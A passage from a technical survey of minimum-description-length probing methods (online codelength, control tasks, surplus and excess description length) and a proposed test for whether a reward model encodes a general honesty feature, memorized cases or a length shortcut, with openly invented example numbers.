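To compare tasks, researchers often divide the uniform codelength by the measured one. This compression ratio is 4.2 in the easy case and 1.2 in the hard one. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to compare how well models encode features of speech sounds in different languages, whose datasets differ in size. But the ratio only partly corrects for dataset size. In the easy case, it is 2.2 for the first 400 labels, which take 180 bits, and 4.2 for all 1,000, with the same vectors and the same kind of probe. The ratio rises because the early blocks, which take more bits per label, make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

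The uniform code is also a weak baseline when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of the texts are honest, a code that ignores the vectors and uses only this frequency needs 0.47 bits per label, a compression ratio of 2.1. A ratio of 2 would therefore be no evidence that the vectors represent honesty.

### What codelength showed on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task that gives each distinct word a random tag. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design that was known to have low selectivity. Each cell below gives the real task first and the control task second. Accuracy is in percent and codelength in kilobits:

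| Layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the variational code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real tags. The contrast is even clearer in layer 0, where the probe is more accurate on the control task than on real grammar, yet the control task still has the longer code. Layer 0 vectors do not depend on context, so the probe can easily identify the word and look up its random tag. Voita and Titov describe the control codes as at least twice as long as the real ones, but in layer 0 the ratio is only 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code.

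The extra bits came from the larger probe that the random tags needed. In layer 1, training pruned the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Training determined the probe's size here, whereas Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a probe small enough to be selective.

The codelength results were also fairly stable. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the control task and two were more accurate on the real task. The variational code was 159 to 163 kilobits long for the real task and 254 to 336 for the control task. Across five random seeds, accuracy was sometimes higher for layer 1 and sometimes for layer 2, while the codelengths differed clearly between layers.

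The order of the results is more stable across probe designs than their size. In layer 1, the online code for the control task ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits across the ten designs, and smaller probes generally had longer codes. The ratio of control to real codelength therefore varied from 5.4 to 8.8. Researchers comparing such ratios between two models should use the same probe design for both.

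The code for real tags was shorter in layer 1 than in layer 2, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity was higher in layer 2. Codelength does not settle this disagreement, because most words nearly always take the same tag, so the shorter code in layer 1 could come from a clearer representation of either grammar or word identity. The control code was also shorter in layer 1, at 470 kilobits against 612 in layer 2, which suggests that word identity was at least part of the reason.

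In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones and compared the result with the trained model on seven tasks. On part-of-speech tagging from layer 1, the random network reached 95.7% accuracy against 97.8% for the trained one, but its online code was about 50% longer, at 294 kilobits against 192. The variational and online codes mostly agreed on these comparisons. The exception was layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). The online code is usually easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe and needs no prior over weights.

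### Recent uses

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses MDL probes to study how language models encode gender. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) applied the online code to explanations of a model's answers rather than to the model's activations. An explanation method scores each input word by its importance to the answer, and the probe uses the top five scores to predict whether the model answered from a supplied text or from memory. They added codelength because their other measure, an estimate of mutual information, does not penalize complexity and tends to overfit.

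Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, combined online codelength with random-label controls. They gave sine waves to a small version of Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, and trained probes on its frozen activations to tell which of two frequency bands each wave belonged to. For the controls, they replaced the real labels with random ones and took any substantial compression of the random labels as a sign of memorization. They found that the decoder's internal layers preserve information about frequency.

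If each wave gets its own random label, however, this control has the same weakness as with accuracy, because no probe can compress the labels in the long run, whatever its capacity. A probe that has memorized earlier random labels may even do worse than the uniform code. If it is 90% confident about each new binary label and wrong half the time, it uses an average of 1.7 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for the uniform code. Such a control can still reveal setup mistakes, such as copies of the same example in different blocks. In Voita and Titov's control, where the same words recurred, the online code compressed the random tags about tenfold in layer 1.

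### Why noisy labels lengthen any code

A long code does not always mean that the representation is at fault. Suppose that annotators mislabel 3% of the texts at random. Even a probe that knows the true rule can do no better than give each recorded label a probability of 0.97 if it agrees with the rule and 0.03 if it does not. This costs 0.19 bits per label on average. In general, the expected codelength obeys

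E[L] ≥ n · H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains about a label Y when the vector X is known. With 3% noise, 1,000 labels cost at least 194 bits on average and 10,000 labels cost at least 1,944. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that with noisy labels the codelength therefore grows without limit as the dataset grows, even after the probe has nothing more to learn.

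With 25% of labels wrong, the minimum is 0.81 bits per label, or 811 bits for 1,000 labels. This is close to the 855 bits of the hard case in the invented example, so the total alone cannot distinguish a label that is hard to read from one that the annotators often got wrong. The code lengths of the separate blocks can help. If the rule is easy and the labels are noisy, the number of bits per label should drop quickly to about 0.81 and stay there. In the hard case it was still falling in the last block, from 0.9 to 0.8, so more labels would probably have reduced it further. Comparing representations on the same set of labels is also safer, because the noise is then the same for each.

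### When more data reverses the ranking

The ranking of two representations can depend on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney and colleagues show this with a constructed example. Each input x is a string of d random bits, and a fixed string s, also of d bits, selects some of the positions. The label is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in the selected positions and 0 otherwise:

y = (x · s) mod 2

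One representation of x is the correct label, flipped with probability α. The other is x itself, unprocessed.

When d = 20 and α = 0.1, a probe given the noisy label only has to copy it. The probe is 90% accurate almost immediately but can never improve, so each label takes 0.47 bits to encode, however many there are. With the raw bits, each example gives the probe one equation about the unknown string s. If a new input is a combination of earlier ones, its label follows from theirs and takes no bits. Otherwise the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and takes 1 bit. After 20 independent examples the probe can solve for s, so later labels take no bits and the total never exceeds 20.

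After 10 labels, the code length is about 5 bits with the noisy label and 10 with the raw bits. The two are equal at around 43 labels. After 1,000 labels, the code length is 469 bits with the noisy label but only 20 with the raw bits. The ranking by accuracy also reverses, since accuracy stays at 90% with the noisy label but rises from near chance to 100% with the raw bits. The example assumes a probe that can solve systems of equations. Neural networks trained in the usual way have great difficulty with this kind of problem, so an ordinary probe might never show the reversal.

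But reversals also occur with ordinary probes and data. Whitney and colleagues measured codelength on ELMo's part-of-speech task with a small and a large dataset. They used nats, which are units of about 1.44 bits:

| Layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Surplus description length | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | over 40,883 | over 474,838 |
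| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 looks best with 461 labels but is clearly the worst with the full dataset. It may be quicker to learn from because a small dataset is enough to find the usual tags of common words, while the benefit of context appears only with more data.

The last two columns show the measures that Whitney and colleagues propose instead. Both start from a tolerance ε, the loss per label at which the researcher would consider the task solved. Write L(i) for the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i labels. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above the tolerance, over an unlimited supply of labels:

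SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that brings the loss down to the tolerance:

εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

In the invented example with four blocks, a tolerance of 0.1 bits gives the easy case a surplus of 90 + 30 + 20 + 0 = 140 bits, and the probe reaches the tolerance between 200 and 400 labels. In the hard case it never does, so the researcher can report only that the surplus is at least 755 bits and that the task needs more than 400 labels. Whitney and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method gives only a bound in such cases. With 461 labels, it gave only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers, where plain codelength would have ranked one layer best.

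The results then depend on the choice of ε. If ε is below the noise in the labels, no probe can reach it and both measures are infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs, or basing it on the practical requirements of the task.

If the tolerance is too high, a shortcut can pass. In the honesty example, suppose a rule based on length agrees with 90% of the labels and 3% of the labels are mistakes. The length rule cannot get below 0.47 bits per label, while a perfect honesty rule can reach 0.19. A probe that reads only length would therefore fail at a tolerance of 0.3 bits but could pass at 0.5. The tolerance can separate the two rules only if the data include enough pairs in which length favors the wrong response.

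### Excess description length

Surplus description length assumes unlimited data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a version that works with any finite dataset. They developed it to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches a new one, but the formula also works for a probe:

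EDL = L_online − n · L_test

Here L_test is the final probe's average loss on held-out data, which replaces the tolerance ε. The result estimates how many bits the probe has learned that help it with new examples. Donoway and colleagues prove that this estimate is not negative on average, as long as further training does not increase the expected loss on new data.

Excess description length differs from regret, which subtracts the loss on the training data rather than the loss on new data. A probe that memorizes 1,000 random binary labels has an online codelength of about 1,000 bits and a training loss near zero, so its regret is about 1,000 bits. The probe has learned nothing that generalizes, so its loss on new labels is still 1 bit each and its excess description length is about zero.

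A low excess description length can also mean that a label is very easy to read. If the final probe uses 0.08 bits per new label in the easy case and 0.75 in the hard case, the excess is 160 bits for the easy case and 105 for the hard one. An even easier label, which uses only 0.01 bits per label after the first block, has an online codelength of 109 bits and an excess of 99, the lowest of the three, because there was so little to learn. The measure helps separate memorization from learning, but researchers need to report the test loss with it.

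Donoway and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples. A higher learning rate might produce a better final probe but use more bits during training. Any online code has this dependence, and Whitney and colleagues warn that order can matter a lot in small datasets. Averaging over several random orders reduces this problem.

### Choosing the probe along with the representation

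All the measures so far depend on the design of the probe, and a design that suits one representation may handicap another. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, therefore choose the best probe separately for each representation and compare the resulting pairs. Their criterion is the Bayesian evidence, the probability of all the labels averaged over every setting of the probe's weights:

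p(y | x, P) = ∫ p_θ(y | x) · α_P(θ) dθ

P is a probe design together with its prior α_P over weights. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability under any weights. One that is too flexible could fit many sets of labels, and only a small share of its possible weights fit the real ones. The evidence is highest for a probe that is just complex enough.

The negative logarithm of the evidence, −log₂ p(y | x, P), is a codelength in bits. It is the length of an online code that sends one label at a time and averages over all plausible weights at each step. The length of the variational code approximates this quantity, exceeding it by the KL divergence between β and the exact distribution of the weights given the labels.

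Immer and colleagues tested their method on 28 tasks, using linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers. Random representations never beat pretrained ones, but the best probe design varied with the task and the representation. For tasks about individual words and grammatical relations, probes with a hidden layer usually worked best on pretrained representations, which counts against the common habit of choosing a linear probe for its simplicity. Even a linear probe could overfit if weight decay was too weak, as it did on German part-of-speech tags.

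When each representation could have its own probe, the simpler representation sometimes did better. On every Turkish task about individual words, fastText had higher evidence than a multilingual version of BERT. Immer and colleagues attribute this to the way fastText builds a word's vector from its parts, which suits a language that expresses grammar through suffixes. Pimentel and colleagues had also found no advantage for BERT on Turkish parts of speech, but they had to explain the result as a failure of their probe. That explanation is unnecessary if the question is how easily a probe can learn the task.

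If the sender chooses the probe after seeing the labels, the sender must also tell the receiver which one it is. Grünwald and Roos's general formula includes a codelength for this choice. With three designs, this adds at most 1.6 bits, which hardly matters. Immer and colleagues also tried a version that sets a separate weight decay strength for every weight, which allows so many possible choices that the added codelength is harder to ignore.

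Evidence also has some of the earlier problems. It is the probability of one particular set of labels, so noise lowers it, and a larger dataset can still change which representation scores best.

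## Applying both methods to a reward model

The test described here is a proposal. No published study seems to have used both control tasks and codelength on a reward model. Huo and colleagues came closest, but they scored their probes by accuracy. Most parts of the test come from published work, but the bit counts in the honesty example are made up.

In that example, the reward model learned from medical and coding pairs, and the developer wants to know whether it applies the same notion of honesty to relationship advice. The developer needs medical pairs from the training data, similar medical pairs held out from training, relationship pairs, and conflict pairs, in which a suspected shortcut favors the wrong response. In this case, the conflict pairs are relationship pairs where the honest answer is shorter. In every pair, the label marks the honest response.

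### Turning a pair into a label to transmit

The researcher runs both responses, each with its prompt, through the frozen reward model and takes the vectors that the reward head reads. A coin flip decides which response comes first, and the probe receives the difference:

d = h(first) − h(second)

P(first is honest) = sigmoid(v · d)

Here v is the list of weights the probe learns. If the honest response always came first, the label would always be the same and a probe could predict it without using the vectors. The coin flip makes both labels equally likely, so the uniform code takes exactly 1 bit per pair.

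The probe has no constant term, so swapping the responses, which turns d into −d, also swaps the two probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a regression of this form to infer a language model's preferences from its choices between options with five numerical attributes.

A linear probe on differences scores each response separately and then subtracts, because v · d equals v · h(first) − v · h(second). *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) revised a conclusion for this reason. Its first version called preference "predominantly relational", meaning that it lay in the comparison and not in either response. In the revised experiment, on 8,000 held-out pairs from the public dataset HH-RLHF, the probe on differences picked the preferred response 61.5% of the time, and a probe trained on single responses did so 60.8% of the time.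 The paper now holds that linear probes can't settle whether preference is relational. A regression on only the differences in length and vector size reached 53.2%, and the proposed test should include a similar baseline.

The online code then works as before, with adjustments for small datasets. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the labels and roughly doubled the total each time. With 1,000 pairs, their first block would contain a single pair, so blocks ending at 32, 63, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 are more practical. The researcher must set the strength of weight decay in advance or choose it using only the labels already sent, since the receiver has no others.

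The absolute number of bits depends on all these choices. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021), which uses online codes to study datasets, therefore interprets a codelength only relative to others from the same learning algorithm. Mehrafarin and Konstas similarly gave each control probe the same weight penalty as the matching real probe. This keeps differences in the penalty out of the comparison, but a penalty tuned for the control labels would better estimate the most the probe could memorize.

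### Why seen and unseen pairs need separate codes

The reward head is a linear probe. It computes w · d, and training has adjusted both w and the network beneath it to make the sign of w · d match the annotator's choice on the training pairs. Suppose a reward model has memorized random labels for 1,000 pairs, so that w · d has the right sign for every pair. A new probe only has to find a direction close to w, so the labels could have a short code even though the model learned no rule.

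The code's length depends on how neatly training has arranged the vectors. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) studied image classifiers that kept training after they had stopped making errors on the training set. Each class's top-layer vectors clustered around their average, and choosing the class with the nearest average gave the same answers as the network. A probe could learn to read labels from vectors like these with very few examples. Most reward models are trained for only one pass through their data, so the effect is probably weaker in them, but it would still shorten the code for pairs seen in training.

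The sender and the receiver both have the vectors in advance, so the code length doesn't count them. It therefore also leaves out any labels that the network stored in its weights and that now shape the vectors. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in information bottleneck theory, which rates a network by how much its vectors retain about the input. They cite an earlier example of a network that had memorized its training labels and still looked well compressed, because the criterion treated the network as fixed in advance. The fix in that theory is to add a term for how much the network depends on its training data, but that term would be very hard to estimate for a reward model with billions of weights. Coding unseen pairs avoids the problem, because their labels never influenced the network.

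The researcher therefore codes the seen and unseen medical pairs separately, with the same probe design and the same number of pairs, and compares the totals:

gap = L(unseen) − L(seen)

If the seen pairs take 150 bits and the unseen ones 900, the reward model has mostly memorized the seen pairs. If the unseen pairs take 300 bits instead, it has learned something that applies to new pairs, whether honesty or a shortcut, and has probably memorized some of the seen pairs too.

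The comparison is fair only if the seen and unseen pairs are otherwise alike. A developer who controls the training can randomly assign pairs to the two sets beforehand. Verhoeven and colleagues assigned whole users, so the model could not learn a user's tastes from pairs in one set and apply them to that user's pairs in the other. With someone else's reward model, the two sets may differ in topic or date. Running the same comparison on the pretrained base model can show how much of the gap existed before preference training.

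### Choosing what counts as a type

Preference pairs rarely repeat the way words do, so the researcher has to group them by a shared feature, such as scenario or annotator, and give each group its own random rule.

A coin flip decides which response is first, so "the first response wins" can't be such a rule. One solution is to let the honest response win in half of the types and the dishonest one in the rest. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of models that control robots, similarly swaps at random which member of a pair counts as better, but it does so separately for each pair, which leaves nothing to memorize. If all pairs of one type share a swap, a probe can learn the swaps, but only by recognizing the type.

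The split should be exactly even. Independent coin flips would put seven or more of the ten topics on the same side about a third of the time. If the topics were equally common, a probe that tracked only honesty, or its opposite, would then be right at least 70% of the time without memorizing anything.

| Type | Random rule | What it makes unlikely, if the control code is long and the real one short |
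| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario, such as a quarrel about money | Honest response wins in half the scenarios | The probe stored a verdict for each scenario |
| Topic, such as drug trials | Honest response wins in half the topics | The probe learned a separate rule for each topic |
| Annotator | Honest response wins for half the annotators | The probe recognized annotators and recalled their tastes |
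| Model that wrote the response | Models get a random ranking, and the higher-ranked writer wins | The probe recognized the writers' styles and memorized a ranking |

Evidence from two datasets suggests that the last two rows matter. In PRISM, a public dataset with responses from 21 language models, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of what reward models memorized was the writer, meaning the model that produced the response. In their other dataset, COMMUNITY, the reward models had learned which recruitment wave a user came from. PRISM has about 41 pairs per user, which is enough for an annotator control. A writer control can use only the first turn of each PRISM conversation, because later turns compare two responses from the same model. COMMUNITY never compares responses from different writers, so a writer control is impossible with that dataset.

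Each type also has to recur often enough. By Hewitt and Liang's reasoning, control accuracy with two labels can be at most s + (1 − s)/2, where s is the share of test pairs whose type appeared in training. With a thousand scenarios of one pair each, that limit is 50% for any probe. Donoway and colleagues use a standard coverage result that helps in choosing the number of scenarios. If N types are equally common, it takes about N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) random draws to see each of them at least once. That is 225 pairs for 50 scenarios and 1,176 for 200, so a set of 1,000 pairs suits 50 scenarios much better than 200.

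Subtracting the vectors also removes much of what the two responses have in common, including the prompt and with it most information about the scenario. A linear probe might fail the control only because its input doesn't identify the scenario, and its high selectivity would then mean little. It would be sensible to repeat both the real task and the control with a probe that has a hidden layer and receives both vectors in full.

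Another option is to prevent memorization instead of measuring it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves entire scenario types out of probe training, so that the probe can't use recurring events as a shortcut. In an online code, the equivalent is to keep all pairs from one scenario in the same block. If the real labels take 300 bits to encode with pairs in random order and 500 with scenarios kept together, the probe in the random-order run relied partly on having been trained on other pairs from the same scenario.

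Neither approach rules out a length shortcut, which is what the conflict pairs are for.

### Reuse across domains

If the reward model has one internal feature for honesty, a probe that has learned to read it in medicine should need few further labels to read it in relationship advice. Call medicine A and relationship advice B. Then define

reuse = L(B) − L(B given A)

where L(B) is the online codelength of the relationship labels for a new probe, and L(B given A) is their codelength for a probe that has already trained on the medical pairs. Both use only unseen pairs.

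Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind for whole networks in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020). It is the amount by which training a network reduces the codelength of new examples, and it is positive when the training task and the new task share patterns. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they estimated that about a quarter of the information needed to tell kinds of animals apart also helps to tell kinds of vehicles apart.

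Their measure also counts general skills, because the whole network can adapt to the new task. For example, a network that had learned handwritten digits needed little new information to learn the same digits with shuffled label names. A linear probe on frozen vectors can carry over only a direction, and if B reversed the meaning of the labels, that direction would make the code longer. The proposed test therefore measures reuse more narrowly, which suits the question of whether two domains share one honesty feature.

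Initializing a linear probe of this kind with the medical weights doesn't change the result if the probe is then trained to convergence on the relationship pairs, because with weight decay it has a single best solution. For the medical pairs to affect the result, they have to stay in the training set, or the weight decay has to pull the weights towards the medical probe's weights instead of towards zero.

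The invented example below has 1,000 pairs per domain. Each column assumes that the reward model learned only one thing. In the ordinary relationship pairs, the honest answer is nearly always the longer one, as it was in medicine.

| Bits for 1,000 relationship pairs | Generalized value | Memorized cases | Length shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L(B) | 300 | 900 | 200 |
| L(B given A) | 120 | 890 | 90 |
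| Reuse | 180 | 10 | 110 |
| Share of L(B) saved | 60% | 1% | 55% |

Memorized cases are easy to identify because they have a long code and almost no reuse. The code is slightly under 1,000 bits because the vectors keep some information about honesty from pretraining. But the shortcut has a shorter code than the value and saves nearly as large a share of its code. A developer who looked only at these numbers could easily prefer the reward model that measures length.

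Conflict pairs, in which the honest answer is shorter, help show whether the probe tracks honesty or length. The researcher freezes the medical probe and uses it to code 1,000 such pairs about relationships. A probe that tracks honesty should need roughly as many bits as on ordinary pairs, perhaps 150. A probe that tracks length assigns high probability to the wrong answers and needs 2,500 bits, compared with 1,000 for pure guessing. That is 2.5 bits per label, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of only 0.18. The researcher freezes the probe because further training on these pairs would soon teach it to favor shorter answers, and the code would shrink again.

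A result like this might still come from the probe rather than the reward model. If honest answers were almost always longer in the medical pairs too, the probe could have learned to read length from a reward model that relies on honesty. Training the medical probe on pairs with balanced lengths reduces this risk. The researcher can also code the conflict pairs without a probe, using the reward model's probability, sigmoid(r(first) − r(second)). If that takes 150 bits and coding with the probe takes 2,500, it was the probe that learned the length shortcut.

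Reuse also depends on which domain comes first. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, a preference for harmful answers spread to relationship advice much more strongly from financial pairs than from medical ones. Low reuse from medicine alone is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no general feature, and testing several starting domains would be better. As a baseline, the researcher can train the first probe on medical control labels with half of them reversed. Reuse should then be about zero or negative.

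### The pattern each candidate predicts

Real reward models probably fall between the three pure cases, so the table includes two mixtures. "Short" means far below 1 bit per pair. The last column uses a frozen medical probe trained on pairs with balanced lengths.

| What the reward model learned | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Reuse from A to B | Conflict pairs in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
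| Generalized value | short | about as short | large | short |
| Length shortcut | short | about as short | large | worse than guessing |
| Memorized cases | short | near guessing | near zero | near guessing |
| Value plus memorized exceptions | short | somewhat longer | large | short |
| A separate honesty rule for each domain | short | about as short | near zero | near guessing |

The length-shortcut row assumes that seen and unseen pairs have the label that length predicts. A probe trained on length-balanced pairs with honesty labels has to find whatever honesty information is left, so the row's last entry comes from the reward model's own scores or from a probe trained on ordinary pairs.

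The last row describes a model that handles honesty well in medicine and coding but uses a different internal direction for each. Ordinary accuracy on new medical pairs would not distinguish this model from one that had learned a general value. Reuse would be low whether the model had memorized cases or learned separate rules, but of the two, only separate rules would give a short code for unseen medical pairs.

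The patterns are harder to tell apart when a reward model's score depends on both honesty and length. The conflict pairs might then take 800 bits, and several combinations of features could produce that number.

### Calibration on reward models with known answers

Nobody has run the test, so nobody knows whether these patterns would appear. A researcher could find out by training reward models for which the correct answer is known. Using the same texts, the researcher could train one model on labels where the honest response always wins and length is balanced, and another on labels where the longer response always wins and honesty is balanced. A third could be trained on random labels, with one rule per scenario, until it ranks every pair correctly. If the test can't tell these three models apart, its results on an ordinary reward model are uninformative.

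Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, did something close to this with images of digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, its color, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns that the network would have to memorize. To measure how hard each clue was to learn, they shuffled everything else and computed an online codelength. From these codelengths they predicted the dataset size at which a network would switch from one clue to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their settings.

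That is good evidence that codelength can track what a network relies on when the features are easy to separate. Marty and colleagues note that real tasks involve several partly predictive features that interact. Even in their experiments, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicted a sudden change. Honesty and length in written answers will be harder to separate than shape and color.

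*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows how to build the text equivalent. Its method exaggerates one feature of a response while preserving the rest, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The features it studied correlated on average at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but at −0.12 with those of people. Padding the dishonest answer produces conflict pairs, and padding a random answer in each pair produces training data for the shortcut model.

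The memorizing model needs more care. Researchers once avoided probing networks that had learned random labels, and an early paper on linear probes called such measurements "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, probed image classifiers trained on partly randomized labels. With one exception, a simple probe on at least one layer of each network predicted the true labels of new images better than the network did, even though the probe was also trained on the corrupted labels.

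In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found that the probes beat chance even before the networks were trained. They also copied what a linear probe had learned into the network's last layer, which in many cases immediately improved its accuracy on new images. A reward model that starts from a pretrained language model has far more useful information before it is trained on preferences. Even after it memorizes random labels, a probe may still read honesty from its vectors quite easily, and the honesty code for unseen pairs could be well below 900 bits. For this calibration model, the gap between seen and unseen pairs on the random labels it learned is the clearer signal. If each scenario has its own rule, the unseen pairs should come from new scenarios, because otherwise the memorized rules would apply to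 them too.

A reward model built on a frozen language model can also calibrate the test, and it takes little compute to train. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains only a linear reward head on top of a frozen language model, Gemma 2. Because Gemma 2's vectors never change, they can't contain any trace of which pairs the head trained on, so the gap between randomly chosen seen and unseen pairs should be zero. If the test finds a gap, either something is wrong with the data split or the gap is within sampling error.

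The probe needs a similar check, and Donoway and colleagues recommend one that uses random labels. If a separate coin flip sets each pair's label, excess description length should average zero. A clearly positive value would point to a leak between the blocks and the test set.

### Annotator disagreement

The invented value code of 120 bits is possible only with very clean labels, because a random error rate of about 1.6% alone requires about that many bits. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, and the dataset records one annotator's choice for each, even a probe that predicted the exact probabilities would need 881 bits per 1,000 pairs. A generalized value would then look almost the same as memorized cases.

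It helps to have several annotators judge each test pair. The researcher can then keep only the pairs on which nearly all of them agree, or encode the share of annotators who chose each option. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* enters each choice twice, once for each option, and weights the two copies by the options' probabilities, so that a 98% preference counts for more than a 52% one. The same weighting would work with annotator shares, and the entropy of those shares gives an estimate of the minimum codelength to compare against.

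Some disagreement, however, is more than noise. Verhoeven and colleagues found that pairs with middling scores in both training and testing often involved charged political topics, where the better response depends on who is asking. If groups of annotators differ consistently, one group's values will look like errors when compared with the other group's labels. Coding each group's labels separately would show whether both sets are easy to read. For honesty, the researcher can avoid much of this problem by constructing pairs with a known honest answer, but the test then leaves out cases that people find hard to judge.

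### Near-duplicates

If the unseen set contains a near-copy of a seen pair, a memorized case can look like generalization. All pairs that share a prompt or reword the same question therefore belong on the same side of the split. Verhoeven and colleagues point to RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which reward models did markedly worse after its creators removed prompts similar to those in common training data.

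Copies within the probe's own data also matter. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) removed test items that a probe could have answered by memorizing its training set. Pretrained models then had significantly higher accuracy than random networks in almost all cases. Voita and Titov had found no such advantage in four of seven datasets on the unfiltered data, which was part of their case for using codelength. Filtering may therefore solve some of the same problems with less computation, at least with large datasets, so it makes sense to filter before computing any codes. Where copies are hard to identify, the researcher can treat each cluster of similar pairs as a type in the control task.

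### Sample size

A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B has vectors with 4,096 entries, many more than the 1,000 pairs in a domain. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) uses a classical formula for what this implies. For n points in general position in p dimensions, the number of labelings that a linear probe without a constant can fit perfectly is

C(n, p) = 2 · Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, p − 1

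When n is no larger than p, this equals 2ⁿ, the number of possible labelings. A linear probe could therefore fit any labeling of 4,096 pairs and half of all possible labelings of 8,192 pairs. At these sizes, its accuracy on its training pairs is uninformative. The online code avoids this problem, but weight decay will strongly affect the early blocks. The researcher could also reduce the vectors to their 100 or so main directions of variation. This adds no bits, since the receiver has the vectors and can compute the same reduction, but it may discard the direction that encodes honesty.

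Sampling error limits which differences are meaningful. A probe that is 95% confident about every pair and right 95% of the time needs an average of 286 bits for 1,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 29 bits. In the invented example, the reuse of 180 bits is much larger than this standard deviation, while the true reuse for memorized cases, measured at 10 bits, could easily be zero. Adding more pairs has limited benefit, because a probe that has already learned B from its own labels gains little from A. Zhang and colleagues found that their measure depends on the number of coded examples and kept that number fixed. Comparisons of reuse between domains should also keep it fixed.

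Conflict pairs need to be encoded separately, however many ordinary pairs there are. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that applies to only a small share of the data adds little to the average. If 20 of the 1,000 relationship pairs were conflict pairs, the length shortcut would add only about 48 bits to the total, which is less than two standard deviations. A separate set of 100 conflict pairs would take about 250 bits to encode with the shortcut and 15 with the value.

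## What probes find in reward models and in their pretrained bases

The main published example of probing reward models is the Multi-dimensional Reward Model Benchmark (MRMBench), which Huo and colleagues released in November 2025. It measures how accurately a linear probe can predict six qualities of a response from a reward model's vectors. Its results are useful but easy to over-interpret unless they are compared with the accuracy of guessing and with results from the model that the reward model was trained from.

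### Six qualities in one frozen vector

Each MRMBench example is a single prompt and response with a label for one quality. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with harm grades from 0 to 3. The labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer, which has ratings from 0 to 4. The easy version merges these grades into two classes per quality, such as harmless and harmful. The hard version has three classes per quality, which for harmlessness separate minor harm from anything worse. Each task has between 9,829 and 14,735 training examples and about 1,000 test examples.

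The probe takes the same input vector as the reward head and trains for one pass through the data. The appendices compare layers and random seeds and add two qualities, fairness and ethics, but they report no control task, codelength or majority-class baseline.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict how useful a reward model is for training a policy. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of data from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, then used each one to fine-tune the same policy by reinforcement learning. For every quality, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting policy beat the original. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test a reward model's choices between responses.

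This is good evidence that probe accuracy can help in choosing a reward model, but weaker evidence about what the reward models learned. The ten reward models differed only in their base model and the amount of data, so anything that improves with a larger base model or more data would correlate with the policy's success. That might include a better shortcut based on answer length, if the judges of the policy liked long answers.

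### What a probe scores by guessing

A majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) show why it matters in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models. Each item describes a situation with two legitimate options, such as one favouring obedience and one favouring personal autonomy. The researchers trained probes on the activations of four open chat models, using 60 items for each of two value scales.

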